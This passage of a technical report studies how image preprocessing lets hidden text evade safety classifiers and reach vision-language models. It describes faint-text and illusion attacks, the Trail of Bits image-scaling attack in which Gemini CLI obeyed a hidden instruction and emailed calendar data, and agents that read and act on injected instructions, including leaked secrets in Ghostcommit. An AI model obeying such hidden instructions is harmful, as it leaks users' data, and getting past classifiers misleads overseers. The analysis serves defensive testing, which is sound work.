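The text in the Ghostcommit image was ordinary and readable. The method relied on reviewers not opening the file, which Hyrax's *Ghostcommit and HalluSquatting* (2026) calls "the PNG your reviewer never loads". A contrast check would have found nothing unusual, so showing reviewers the image next to the code would have helped more.

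VLMs that read medical images have the same weakness. Christian Schneider's *Multimodal prompt injection* describes a 2025 *Nature Communications* study by Clusmann and colleagues that used 594 attack samples to test whether instructions in cancer-related images could change a VLM's diagnosis. Every model tested was susceptible, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Schneider says the models could read instructions that people could not see. This again fits faint or tiny lettering better than steganography.

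An engineer who has the file and the system can classify a new claim of hidden content fairly quickly. If increasing the contrast reveals letters, the image contains faint text. If it doesn't, the engineer can repeat the test with the system's tools switched off. If the effect stops, it probably depended on a decoder. If it continues, that suggests adversarial changes to the image. None of the three public disclosures depended on steganography.

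### Checking for faint text

Contrast stretching makes faint text visible by spreading a narrow range of values over the full scale:

new value = 255 × (old value − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

In a patch that contains only the pixel values 245 and 255, the formula turns the text black and leaves the page white. It usually does almost nothing to a whole photograph, because the photo already contains values near 0 and 255. The software therefore has to stretch small regions separately. The software should also stretch red, green and blue separately, because converting to grey first can erase text that differs from its background mainly in hue.

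The engineer then runs text recognition on the unstretched image and on copies with moderate and strong contrast stretching. Words that appear only in the stretched copies are faint, and the engineer can look up their original colours and calculate the contrast ratio. Conventional text recognition can fail on distorted text such as DeepKeep's, so a VLM should also transcribe the same copies. The check should start with the image as the guarded model receives it. If the model can also request crops from the original file, that file needs the same check.

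Stretching also amplifies harmless variation. A white area in a JPEG may contain values from 253 to 255, and the formula turns this compression noise into black and white speckle. Text recognition rejects most speckle but occasionally finds stray letters in it. Leaving patches unstretched when their range is below a small limit reduces these errors but misses any text fainter than that limit. Requiring several complete words is less drastic, although it can miss a short message.

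Watermarks are harder to dismiss because they contain real words. Photo agencies print faint names across their pictures, offices stamp "DRAFT" across documents, and the back of a scanned page can show through the paper. Screenshots also contain greyed-out buttons and pale hint text in empty form fields.

Ordinary web pages often fail the accessibility standard too. Askem cites a 2024 study by the accessibility organisation WebAIM that found low-contrast text on 81% of a million home pages, and a11ybot's *1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum)* gives 79.1% for a different edition of this yearly survey. An alarm set at 4.5 to 1 would flag about four in five pages in either edition. Much of the flagged text is probably still easy to notice, so the survey does not show how common text near 1.09 to 1 is.

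Faintness alone is therefore a poor reason to block an image. It is more useful to run the recovered words through the same classifiers that examine ordinary text, and to treat an instruction addressed to an AI system very differently from a photographer's name.

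## Pictures whose message appears only from a distance

Some pictures contain a message that people notice but models miss, even though it is large and all of it reaches the model. The message lies in the picture's coarse pattern of light and dark, while the fine detail shows an ordinary scene. This is the reverse of faint text, which a model can read although people overlook it.

### Coarse and fine detail

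*Hybrid images* (Oliva, Torralba and Schyns, 2006) presents still pictures that people interpret differently depending on how far away they stand. Each combines the fine detail of one picture with the coarse shapes of another. In one example, faces that look sad up close seem to change expression when the viewer steps back a few metres.

The effect depends on the angle that a detail covers in the viewer's field of vision. For small details, this is roughly

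angle in degrees = 57.3 × size / distance.

People with normal sight can make out details as small as about 0.017 degrees. Suppose a picture on a large screen shows leaves 0.5 mm across that form letters 60 mm high. From 50 cm away, each leaf covers about 0.057 degrees, so the viewer sees foliage. From 3 metres, each leaf covers less than 0.01 degrees and blurs into its neighbours, but the letters still cover more than a degree and are easy to read.

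Shrinking the picture has the same effect. At a scale ratio of 8, area averaging blends leaves 4 pixels wide into their surroundings, while letters 400 pixels high shrink to 50 pixels and stay legible. Shrinking destroyed the small letters in the earlier example of a huge picture, but here it makes the text easier to read. A user scrolling through thumbnails may notice a word that a reviewer overlooks at full size.

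Such pictures became common after the release of Stable Diffusion, an openly available AI image generator, because generators can arrange the objects in a scene to form a chosen shape. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a well-known example in which the clothes of people on a busy street at night form the word "OBEY". It also cites a 2023 report that people were using the technique to spread extremist symbols and slogans.

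### What moderation systems missed

To test moderation systems, Qu and colleagues generated 1,860 images from 62 hateful messages (23 text and 39 pictures of symbols) and 30 descriptions of harmless scenes. Three members of the research team looked for the message in each original image and, if they found nothing, in blurred and shrunken copies. They judged by majority vote that 1,571 images contained a complete message, which was readily visible in 1,031 and subtle in 540.

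Of the images with hidden text, 59% were in the subtle group. The annotators knew which messages to look for, so an ordinary reviewer who opens only the full-size picture might miss even more.

The researchers then tested six safety classifiers and nine VLMs. The best classifier flagged 24.5% of the images with hidden symbols and 20.9% of those with hidden text. The best VLM results were 9.0% and 10.2%. The table shows some of the results. Its VLM figures are averages over three yes-or-no prompts, and its last column comes from a separate test on pictures that hid harmless digits.

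| Model | Plain text flagged | Plain symbols flagged | Hidden text flagged | Hidden symbols flagged | Harmless digits wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16, an open-source classifier | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2% | 23.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 2% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3% |
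| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 0% |

GPT-4o flagged every message when it was shown plainly, so a failure to recognize the messages as hateful cannot explain why it failed on the hidden ones. The perfect score means little, because the researchers had used GPT-4o to choose the messages and discarded any that it did not consider hateful.

Qu and colleagues call the detection figures "accuracy", but the figures cover only hateful images, so a model that flagged every picture would score 100%. GPT-4o flagged hateful pictures about as often as harmless ones with digits, although the researchers concluded that the models were generally reliable on harmless illusions. Q16, the best classifier, was only slightly better at telling the two apart. LLaVA-Next, the VLM that detected 10.2% of hateful images when prompted to reason step by step, also wrongly flagged 9% of the pictures with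 digits.

The VLMs failed mainly at seeing the hidden content, rather than at judging whether it was hateful. When the researchers asked them openly what they could see in 260 pictures with hidden digits, the best model identified the digit only 9.5% of the time.

### Why the models miss the message

Qu and colleagues attribute the failure to the image encoder, the part of a model that turns pixels into a description the rest of the model can use. They examined CLIP, the encoder in several of the tested models, and found that its descriptions grouped the pictures by scene, regardless of the message they contained. They also mapped which parts of one picture CLIP associated with particular words. The maps for "truck" and "red bricks" highlighted the right places, but the map for the hidden symbol's name did not.

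They suggest that CLIP learned this from its training data. Most of its training pictures date from before 2021, when AI-made illusions were rare, and captions usually describe the most obvious objects. CLIP also processes a picture in one fixed way, while a person can squint or step back.

Later work partly revises this account. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the encoder of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open VLM. They trained simple classifiers on the encoder's internal data to see what information it contained. The classifiers distinguished pictures with hidden text from matching pictures without it almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were much worse at identifying the character, with best scores of 0.72 for ten Chinese characters and 0.61 for ten Latin letters. The encoder therefore detects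 hidden content but represents the character's identity poorly.

Fine texture seems to be the main obstacle. Blurring the full-size pictures raised the model's reading score from 26.4 to 39.3 out of 100, although the model received the same number of tokens. A standard method of increasing contrast made almost no difference. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in CLIP. When the characters were plain, nearly all the regions that received the most attention lay on them. The share fell to about 60% for hidden characters, and rose to about 74% when the researchers removed fine detail.

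A safety classifier and the model it guards can therefore receive identical pixels and both fail to detect a message that people can see. Comparing their inputs would not reveal this failure, and giving both the same copy would not fix it. The model is unlikely to act on a message it doesn't detect, so the main danger is to the audience. A website may publish the picture, or an image generator may deliver it, after it passes every automated check.

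### Blurring, training and false alarms

Qu and colleagues tried several ways of processing the pictures before moderation. Blurring them and then equalising their contrast worked best, raising GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. Equalising contrast is similar to the contrast stretching used for faint text. These figures again count only hateful images, and the researchers did not report how many harmless pictures the models flagged after the same processing.

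They also trained a classifier on about 3,000 illusions, half of them hateful and half with harmless content such as digits or the outline of a chair. It classified 93.8% of the test images correctly when the researchers retrained all of CLIP, but only 63.7% when they trained only the parts they had added to it. The 93.8% counts false alarms as errors, and the published figures imply that the classifier caught about 95% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. All the harmless test images were also illusions, so the result doesn't show how often the classifier would wrongly flag ordinary photographs.

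*Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) tested detectors on the same collection, including its harmless digits. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures caught and the share of harmless pictures passed. Guessing scores 50% on this measure, and rules based on a single fixed filter reached at most about 60%. Some filters caught more of the hateful pictures but also caused more false alarms. These rules did not use GPT-4o, so the result does not show how many false alarms GPT-4o would raise on blurred pictures, but it is a good reason to measure them.

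Their own detector makes seven versions of each picture and learns which to rely on. It reached 93.2% balanced accuracy, catching 95.9% of the hateful pictures and passing 90.6% of the harmless digits. However, it compares each picture with a library of known messages, and it performed worse on unfamiliar families of symbols. A platform could use it to find known slurs and symbols but not to read whatever a new picture contains.

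Blurring also damages ordinary content. When Tu and colleagues applied the blur and contrast treatment to plain pictures of small characters, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 0.7%. On SimpleVQA, a set of factual questions about ordinary images, the treatment reduced a model's accuracy from 47.5% to 9.5%. Sending processed copies with the original kept accuracy at 46.5%. An operator should therefore send a blurred or reduced copy with the original instead of replacing it.

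### What newer models can read

The models in the 2025 study are now old, but newer ones still perform poorly on the original pictures. When Tu and colleagues tested models on characters hidden in realistic scenes, GPT-5.2 identified 3.3% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 3.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.2%, while ten human participants averaged 99.0%. Prompting the models to imagine squinting or stepping back made little difference.

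Supplying the original image along with three copies, blurred and shrunk by different amounts, helped much more, raising the scores to 50.2% for GPT-5.2, 41.9% for Claude and 56.6% for Gemini. The copies had to vary because heavy blurring and shrinking reveal large characters but destroy small ones, which is a reason to scan images at several sizes.

Peng and colleagues collected 1,076 pictures, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation system. People had hidden web addresses, contact details and slogans in them. Six human readers scored 98.6 on a measure of how closely a transcription matches all the text in the picture, where 100 is a perfect match.

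| Model | Original | Reduced to one-eighth of its width and height | Reduced to 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |

In this test, the reduced copy replaced the original. It more than doubled the scores of Gemini and the two Qwen models at the smallest size but did not help GPT-6 Astra, and it halved Claude's score. This may be partly because the score includes ordinary visible text, which shrinking can make unreadable. A team should test reduced copies on its own model before relying on them.

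The scores probably understate how well these models read a typical picture of this kind, because the collection came from cases that a moderation model had failed on. Nearly all the pictures also mix Chinese characters with Latin letters. Claude scored 14.3 on the Chinese and 33.5 on the Latin, so some of its errors may be due to the language. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released new models, which may do better.

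Training made far more difference than size. Peng and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-9B to match the answers of a copy of itself that had also received a reduced picture and the correct text. Afterwards it scored 88.6 on the original pictures alone. It scored 71.1 when only the vision part was retrained and 29.3 when only the language part was, which supports the view that the encoder is a large part of the problem. The retrained model became slightly worse at reading ordinary documents, and its score on one standard test fell from 95.9 to 93.0. It also did not improve on pictures in which the strokes of the hidden characters had mostly disappeared.

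### Why results vary between tests

*SemVink*, an early study by Li, Cai and Wang (2025), tested 11 VLMs on HC-Bench, a set of 112 pictures with hidden words or objects. The models recognised almost nothing in the originals but between 91% and 100% after the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels. Even a small CLIP-based classifier takes 224-pixel images, so its normal preprocessing would not shrink a picture that far.

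Later tests did not reproduce those scores. On the 56 HC-Bench pictures with hidden text, Peng and colleagues found that reducing the width and height to one-eighth raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only from 5.4% to 33.9% and Claude Opus 5's from 5.4% to 19.6%. Two human readers, who were allowed to squint, recovered an average of 35.7%, so many of the pictures are hard for people too. Chen and Soydaner tested a much smaller model and found that shrinking the pictures lowered its accuracy on the whole set from 17.0% to 2.7%. The studies used different models and picture sizes, but the questions may also have affected the scores. If a model failed Li and colleagues' first question, they asked a second one that contained the correct answer, which makes it easier for a model to agree without having recognised anything.

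The choice of message also affects the results. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ControlTrace*, tested an older open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 6,000 pictures. It recognised 2.6% of hidden words and 6.3% of hidden shapes in the originals. Shrinking the pictures raised recognition to 53.6% for words but only 19.4% for shapes. In another test, rearranging the letters of real words into nonsense reduced accuracy by 23 to 35 percentage points, depending on the method. The model may have been completing familiar words from partial evidence, so a test using only common words could exaggerate how well a system reads names, codes or web addresses.

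Liu and colleagues also trained a small network to reconstruct the hidden shape before the VLM reads it. Accuracy reached about 60% for both shapes and words, and the extra step took only 7.4 milliseconds. But the training pictures were all made in one way. On pictures from one other generator setup, accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 22.6% for giving the VLM several blurred and reduced copies. A specialised detector like this therefore needs regular tests on pictures from new generators.

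### Models that change the view themselves

Some systems can resize or filter a picture while working on an answer. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VACoT*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to use such tools, with hidden-text pictures among its training examples. It scored 61.2% on HC-Bench, compared with 2.7% for the model they started from. Another model of the same size could write its own image-processing code but had not had this training, and it scored 1.8%, which suggests that having the tools is not enough if the model has not learned when to zoom out.

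Stronger agents may be better at working this out. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested three agents that could write code to examine an image, on 85 general visual tasks such as following a path or counting loops. The agents solved between 25% and 51% of the tasks, while the best model without tools solved 10.6%. Their advantage was largest on tasks where a simple measurement could replace looking. None of the tasks involved hidden pictures, and it is hard to find published tests of whether a leading agent will zoom out on one without being told to.

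## What agents do with content their users cannot see

An agent acts on the picture of the screen it receives, so a difference between that picture and what its user sees can lead to a wrong click or leaked data as well as a wrong answer. The agent may miss or misplace something its user can see plainly, which is common enough that vendors publish advice about it. It may also read an instruction its user never saw. The evidence for this comes from security demonstrations and a few experiments.

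### How an agent receives the screen

A screenshot agent works in a loop. The model requests a screenshot, and a program on the user's computer captures the screen and usually shrinks the image before sending it to the model. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as clicking a point or typing text. The program carries out the action, and the loop repeats.

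Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build such agents, requires an image in reply only when the model requests a screenshot or a zoomed-in view. For a click or a keystroke, a short text such as "OK" is enough. This confirms that the program sent the click, but the model cannot tell whether the click hit the right button until the next screenshot.

Developers can widen this gap to save time and money. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes an experimental setting that lets the model send several actions in one request. If the first click misses, the remaining actions still run. The guide also recommends removing old screenshots from the conversation, because each takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. Its suggested settings remove them in batches of 25 and always keep the latest three. A placeholder that reads "[Image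 omitted]" replaces each removed screenshot, so the agent can no longer see a warning from forty clicks ago that the user may still remember.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also shrinks every screenshot before the model sees it. According to Anthropic, it reduces a 3,456 × 2,234 pixel capture from a 16-inch MacBook Pro to about 1,372 × 887, and users cannot change the target size. The smaller picture takes 49 × 32 = 1,568 tokens, exactly the limit of Anthropic's standard tier. Each of its pixels covers about 6.3 pixels on the screen, so small print that the user can easily read may be illegible to the model.

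Some things on the user's screen never reach the model. Certain drop-down menus belong to the operating system instead of the web page, so a screenshot of the page leaves them out. The user sees an open menu that the agent doesn't, and the agent appears to be failing at a simple task. Claude Code also deliberately leaves its terminal window out of its screenshots, so that the user can follow the agent's progress without the model receiving its own output. This is harmless, but a recording of the user's screen won't show exactly what the agent received, so an engineer investigating a mistake needs the screenshots that the program sent.

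### When a click lands in the wrong place

The model gives the position of a click in pixels, counted from the top-left corner of the picture it received. If that picture is smaller than the screen, the program has to convert the position:

screen position = returned position × (screen width / picture width).

The same rule applies to height. Suppose the screen measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and the centre of a "Submit" button is 1,600 pixels from the left and 900 from the top, or (1600, 900). On Anthropic's standard tier, the screenshot shrinks to 1,456 by 819, which moves the button's centre to about (1213, 682). A model that locates the button perfectly returns those coordinates, and the program determines what happens next.

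| What the program does | Where the click lands | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Converts from the true width of 1,456 | (1600, 899) | 1 pixel |
| Uses the returned numbers unchanged | (1213, 682) | 387 pixels left, 218 above |
| Converts from an assumed width of 1,568 | (1485, 835) | 115 pixels left, 65 above |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make, because a developer may apply the 1,568-pixel edge limit and forget the stricter token limit. A click 115 pixels off can land on a neighbouring button, such as "Delete" instead of "Submit".

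The error grows with distance from the top-left corner. For a menu at (40, 20), the model returns (30, 15). Without conversion, the click lands 10 pixels too far left and 5 too high, but it will probably still open the menu. A developer who tests only that menu will conclude the clicks are accurate, so a useful test includes targets near the bottom-right corner.

In May 2026, Anthropic called this mismatch the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. According to its current documentation, the API guards against this by rejecting oversized screenshots that a program returns to Anthropic's own computer-use or browser-use tools, rather than shrinking them as it would other images. An application that shrinks its own screenshots also has to convert the click positions back to the original scale.

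Macs with high-resolution screens often need a further conversion, because the captured picture has twice as many pixels in each direction as the grid the computer uses for mouse positions. On the MacBook above, a click at (1000, 600) in the small picture corresponds to (2519, 1511) in the full capture. The mouse grid is only 1,728 by 1,117, so a program that doesn't halve those numbers to (1259, 756) will aim outside the screen.

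Correct conversion cannot restore lost detail. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3,840 by 2,160 screen shrinks to about 5 pixels in a 1,280 by 720 picture. If the model aims three pixels from the checkbox's centre in that picture, the click lands nine pixels from the centre on the screen and misses the box, which extends only eight. Anthropic recommends letting the model zoom in on crowded parts of the screen. In its internal tests, cutting the screenshot into tiles did not improve accuracy, and several common resizing methods gave identical results. Those tests measured clicks on ordinary software, so they are no guide to images designed to exploit a particular resampling filter.

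### The Trail of Bits disclosure

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that an assistant could obey text that appeared only after its software had shrunk an image. The company's main demonstration, described in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A user gave it an image that looked harmless at full size, but the smaller copy that reached the model contained an instruction. The model followed the instruction and used Zapier, a service that connects apps, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address.

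The researchers also got image-scaling attacks to work on five other products or routes:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's website for developers, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, through a separate command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

Trail of Bits gives details of stolen data only for Gemini CLI and reports no success rates, so the disclosure shows that the attack was possible in these products but not how often it would work. Even a careful user could have done little to catch it, because Gemini CLI showed no preview of the image and Vertex AI Studio showed the original high-resolution version, not the downscaled one the model received.

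A permission setting allowed the calendar data to be sent out without the user's approval. Gemini CLI connects to outside tools through servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI* explains that a setting called "trust" skips every confirmation for the tools on a given server. Google leaves it off by default, but according to Trail of Bits, the default configuration for Zapier's server turned it on.

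With the trust setting off, Gemini CLI asks before it uses a tool. The user can allow the action once, always allow that tool, always allow every tool on that server, or cancel. Allowing the whole server has much the same effect as turning the trust setting on, so a check of an installation needs to cover earlier approvals as well as the configuration file. A confirmation request would have given the user a chance to notice an unexpected email, although the instruction would still have been in the model's copy.

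Neither Trail of Bits nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* reports a response from Google or Genspark, though the companies may have responded elsewhere.

The permissions have since become stricter. The command in Zapier's current instructions for Gemini CLI does not turn on the trust setting, so Google's default should apply to new installations. People who set up the connection earlier may still have the old configuration. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that Google was also making Gemini CLI's automatic approval mode apply the user's list of permitted tools more strictly. The mode had ignored that list, so an injected instruction could have run any tool, including one that executes commands on the computer.

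These changes limit what an instruction can do if the model obeys it, but the instruction can still reach the model. It is hard to find a public statement on whether Google has changed how the affected products shrink images, so an operator who relies on one of them should test the current version.

### Instructions that appear only in a small copy

The Trail of Bits demonstrations do not show how often models read such instructions. Zhao and colleagues measured this with 300 images, each 512 by 512 pixels, that combined 30 hidden instructions with 10 kinds of scene. They shrank each image to four sizes and asked four commercial VLMs to describe it and report any text. Another model, which did not receive the image, compared each description with the hidden instruction.

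An image counted as a success if the VLM missed the instruction in the 512-pixel version but reported it from the smaller one.

| Size of the smaller copy | Scale ratio | Average success rate | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 8 | 58.75% | 54.33% to 62.67% |
| 128 pixels | 4 | 17.68% | 7.0% to 30.7% |
| 224 pixels | 2.3 | 6.85% | No model above 10.7% |
| 336 pixels | 1.5 | 5.60% | No model above 10.7% |

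The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash. They performed similarly at 64 pixels but differed widely at 128, where the rate was 30.7% for Claude and 7.0% for Gemini.

The effect is therefore weak at the sizes that commercial models normally receive. Under Anthropic's published rules, a 512-pixel image reaches Claude at full size, and gpt-6-astra keeps it at that size even on the "low" setting. The results matter more for systems that pass tiny thumbnails to a model.

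If a model read the instruction at both sizes, the image counted as a failure, even though the instruction had reached the model. The low success rates at 224 and 336 pixels therefore mean that the models rarely read the two copies differently, and they may have read the text more often than those rates suggest. The study had no human participants, so it did not measure how many of the instructions a person would have noticed at full size.

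The fall in the success rate also has two possible explanations, the small size of the copies and the high scale ratio. The experiment cannot separate them because all the originals were the same width, so the smallest copies were also the most strongly shrunk. If the ratio is the cause, a much larger original could produce the effect at an ordinary input size. A file 6,000 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of about 5.5 on Claude's standard tier, which is between the two highest ratios in the study.

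### Reading an instruction and obeying it

Zhao and colleagues also tested what agents did with the instructions they read. They placed the images on web pages with both ordinary controls and controls belonging to the imagined attacker, then gave the pages to agents based on Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4o. They recorded whether each agent reported the hidden instruction and whether it took an action relevant to it.

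| Result | Gemini-3-Flash, baseline | Gemini-3-Flash, new images | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the instruction | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
| Took a relevant action | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |
| Did both | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.00% | 3.67% |

The new images made the agents read an instruction much more often, but the agents rarely acted on it. If each percentage refers to 300 cases, relevant actions rose from 7 to 12 for Gemini and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o, differences small enough to be due to chance. The increases in reading, 91 cases for Gemini and 53 for GPT-4o, are much too large to be due to chance.

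The share of cases in which an agent both reads and acts is the product of two rates:

share that read and act = share that read × share of those readers that act.

Gemini read 67.67% of the instructions and acted on 5.9% of those, so its overall rate of harmful behaviour was 4.00%. GPT-4o read 30.33% and acted on 12.1% of those, for an overall rate of 3.67%. A test of reading alone would have made Gemini look far more exposed, although the two agents' rates of harmful behaviour were nearly the same. Each agent acted on only 11 or 12 instructions, so the difference between the shares they acted on is uncertain.

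Measuring only an agent's actions can also mislead, because an agent that ignores a hidden instruction may have read and rejected it or may have been unable to read it. In the second case, the good result may disappear when the vendor releases a model with sharper vision or raises the input size. Reading a hidden instruction isn't harmful in itself, and it is useful if the agent tells the user about it.

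The two rates also need different fixes. Changing how software prepares images can reduce the share of hidden instructions that a model reads. Training and the software around the model can both reduce the share that it obeys. In the Ghostcommit demonstration, for example, Claude Sonnet leaked secrets in two coding tools but refused in a third, so a test of the model alone could not have predicted both outcomes.

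Anthropic works mainly on the second rate. During training, it shows Claude simulated web pages and applications that contain injected instructions, and rewards the model for recognising and refusing them. It also runs classifiers on content entering the model's context, including text in images. These classifiers check what the model is about to process instead of the original file, so they should be less likely to miss text that appears only after the image is shrunk. However, Anthropic does not specify exactly which version of the image they receive.

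As of May 2026, the classifiers ran automatically with Anthropic's official computer-use tool but not with screenshot and click tools that developers wrote themselves, so two products built on the same Claude model could have different protection. Anthropic's guide gives no figures for how often its agents resist injected instructions. It describes pausing for the user's approval before irreversible actions as the single most effective protection.

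The agents in Zhao and colleagues' test are also no longer the strongest available. Newer agents may read more hidden text and follow less of it, so neither the 4.00% nor the 3.67% is a reliable estimate for a current product.

### Weighing the two results

Trail of Bits demonstrated real data loss, while Zhao and colleagues found a weak effect at ordinary input sizes. These findings are compatible, partly because the images worked differently. Trail of Bits worked out how each product shrank images and then exploited that method. Zhao and colleagues hid words in the coarse pattern of a scene and did not tailor the images to any vendor's software. An attacker who knows which filter a product uses could therefore achieve higher rates than the low ones Zhao and colleagues found at 224 and 336 pixels.

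The agents in the demonstrations also had different powers. In the calendar case, the model could read private data and send email without anyone's approval, so one success was enough to cause harm. An assistant that can only answer questions might give a wrong answer after reading the same instruction, but it could not email out anyone's calendar data.

Even a 4% rate matters if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each page gave an independent 4% chance of a relevant action, an agent that visited 17 such pages would have about a 50% chance of taking at least one. At the baseline rate of 2.33%, the chance would be about 33%, so the new images would add only part of the risk. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that ignores an image once will often ignore it again.

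An image on a web page should be harder to exploit through resizing than an uploaded file, because an attacker can't control exactly how it is resized. The browser draws the image at a size that depends on the window and the zoom level, and then the agent's program shrinks the whole screenshot. Trail of Bits' main demonstration used a file that the user supplied directly, so its success may not carry over to screenshots.

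An agent can also obey a command hidden in an image that looks normal to a person at every size. Scientific American describes a study led by Lukas Aichberger in which people would see a picture of a celebrity while the agent's model interpreted it as a command to share personal data. The researchers altered certain pixels to suit the way the model processes images. This required access to the model, so agents built on open models were the most exposed. These images are adversarial examples and do not depend on resizing. A user who previewed the exact copy the model receives would still see only the celebrity, so protection has to come from elsewhere, such as limits on what the agent can do without approval.

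## Testing whether the classifier and the model see the same image

The inventory of components shows where a safety classifier and its guarded model could receive different pictures. To find out whether they do, and whether the difference changes any decisions, an engineer can run a test in five steps:

1. Save the exact input of each component and compare the saved copies.
2. Build a set of test images from ordinary uploads and harmless marks.
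3. Run the classifier on its own view and again on the guarded model's view.
4. Ask both systems to report the marks.
5. Repeat the test after every change of library or model.

No published study seems to have done all this for a safety classifier and the model it guards, but most of the steps have precedents, several from autumn 2026.

### Comparing the inputs

The engineer saves each input immediately before it enters the classifier or the model, after all resizing, cropping and padding, and computes its cryptographic digest, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one value changes. Two inputs with the same digest can be treated as identical.

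A digest of the pixel values alone is not enough to show that two inputs match. Cakiroglu and colleagues certified their matching pairs with digests that also covered the array's shape, its number type and all the other data that the preprocessing software passes on. They then changed each field separately to confirm that the digest changed too. The method still depends on listing every field, including any read from the original file by a second route.

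Tensors for different models will almost never match, because each model has its own image size and range of values. The engineer should therefore also save each picture after resizing but before the software rescales the pixel values. If those copies match, the views are identical. If they don't, the digests show only that something differs, which could be one pixel in a corner or the whole scene. Someone then has to compare the dimensions, measure the differences and look at the two copies side by side.

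Digests are most useful within a single component. The same photo should give the same digest on the test machine and the production server, and on repeated runs unless the preprocessing contains a random step. A certified alias of the kind described earlier is a good check of the set-up because its two files look different but must produce the same digest.

### Building the test images

Ordinary uploads show how often a mismatch matters in practice, while images with test marks added show which details get lost. Vohra and Xu (2026) give a good example of such marks in *Know When to Zoom*, in a test they call an eye exam. Each image contained one random five-character code on a small white label against a plain grey background. They left out look-alikes such as O and 0. With the 22 letters and digits they used, a blind guess would be right about once in five million tries. A thick red ring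 made the label easy to find, so the test measured reading rather than searching.

They printed the codes at ten heights from 4 to 128 pixels, on four canvases from 1,024 to 8,000 pixels wide, with 20 codes per combination, for a total of 800 images. Twenty codes per combination are enough for a rough curve, but a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 100 codes per combination, the margin falls to about 10 points.

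Random codes are better than words, which models can partly guess. Each image should also contain only a few marks, because a crowded one would make the view seem worse than it is. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, found that Qwen3-VL located both targets when an image contained two, but only 22% of them when it contained 96, although the targets took up the same number of tokens.

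Marks near the edges of a test image reveal cropping, and an asymmetrical letter such as F shows whether software has rotated or mirrored the image. Patches of known colours reveal changes in brightness or hue. The test images should include some with transparent backgrounds and cover every file type the product accepts.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten letter heights, four contrasts, five positions, three kinds of transparency and four file types make 2,400 combinations, which would take 48,000 images at 20 codes per combination. It makes sense to test every height with every contrast, which takes 800 images, because shrinking an image fades thin strokes. Varying the other three properties one at a time, with letters large enough to read easily, adds only 180 images.

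People should check the marks too. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), ten participants read 300 images that each contained two pieces of text, one drawn in outlines and one in shading. At 512 pixels, they read both texts in 96.0% of the images. At 64 pixels, they read none of the outlined text but 98.7% of the shaded text. A person's answer is therefore useful only with a record of the size of the image they saw.

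Testing with clean marks gives a best-case result. *Hawkeye* found that models need much larger letters in everyday scenes, so a team should also test with photographs of some printed codes.

### Running one classifier on two views

It is better to keep the classifier, the policy and the blocking threshold fixed and change only the picture. Comparing the classifier's verdict with the guarded model's answer would change both the picture and the system that interprets it.

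*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) used this approach with two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA. The researchers gave each model images preprocessed by the other's rules and kept the weights, prompts and scoring the same. Changing only the preprocessing altered how much a model relied on the image when the image and text conflicted. The study did not involve safety classifiers, and the researchers do not claim that preprocessing explains the whole difference between the two models.

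The classifier's own software can invalidate this step by resizing the picture again. Suppose the guarded model receives a square picture 1,932 pixels wide, but the classifier accepts only pictures 896 pixels wide. If the engineer gives the classifier the larger picture, its software will shrink it to 896 pixels. The test will then compare the classifier's usual view with a near copy of that view, so the classifier will appear to see what the model sees even when it doesn't.

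One solution is to cut the larger picture into overlapping tiles of 896 pixels, nine in this case, and count the image as flagged if the classifier flags any tile. But nine tiles give the classifier nine chances to raise a false alarm, and each tile shows less of the scene. A fair comparison therefore needs a second set of the same tiles, reduced to the level of detail in the classifier's usual view and then enlarged back to 896 pixels, so that the two sets differ only in detail.

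### A worked comparison

Suppose a team runs its classifier on both views of 1,000 images. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Flagged in the model's view | Not flagged in the model's view | Total |
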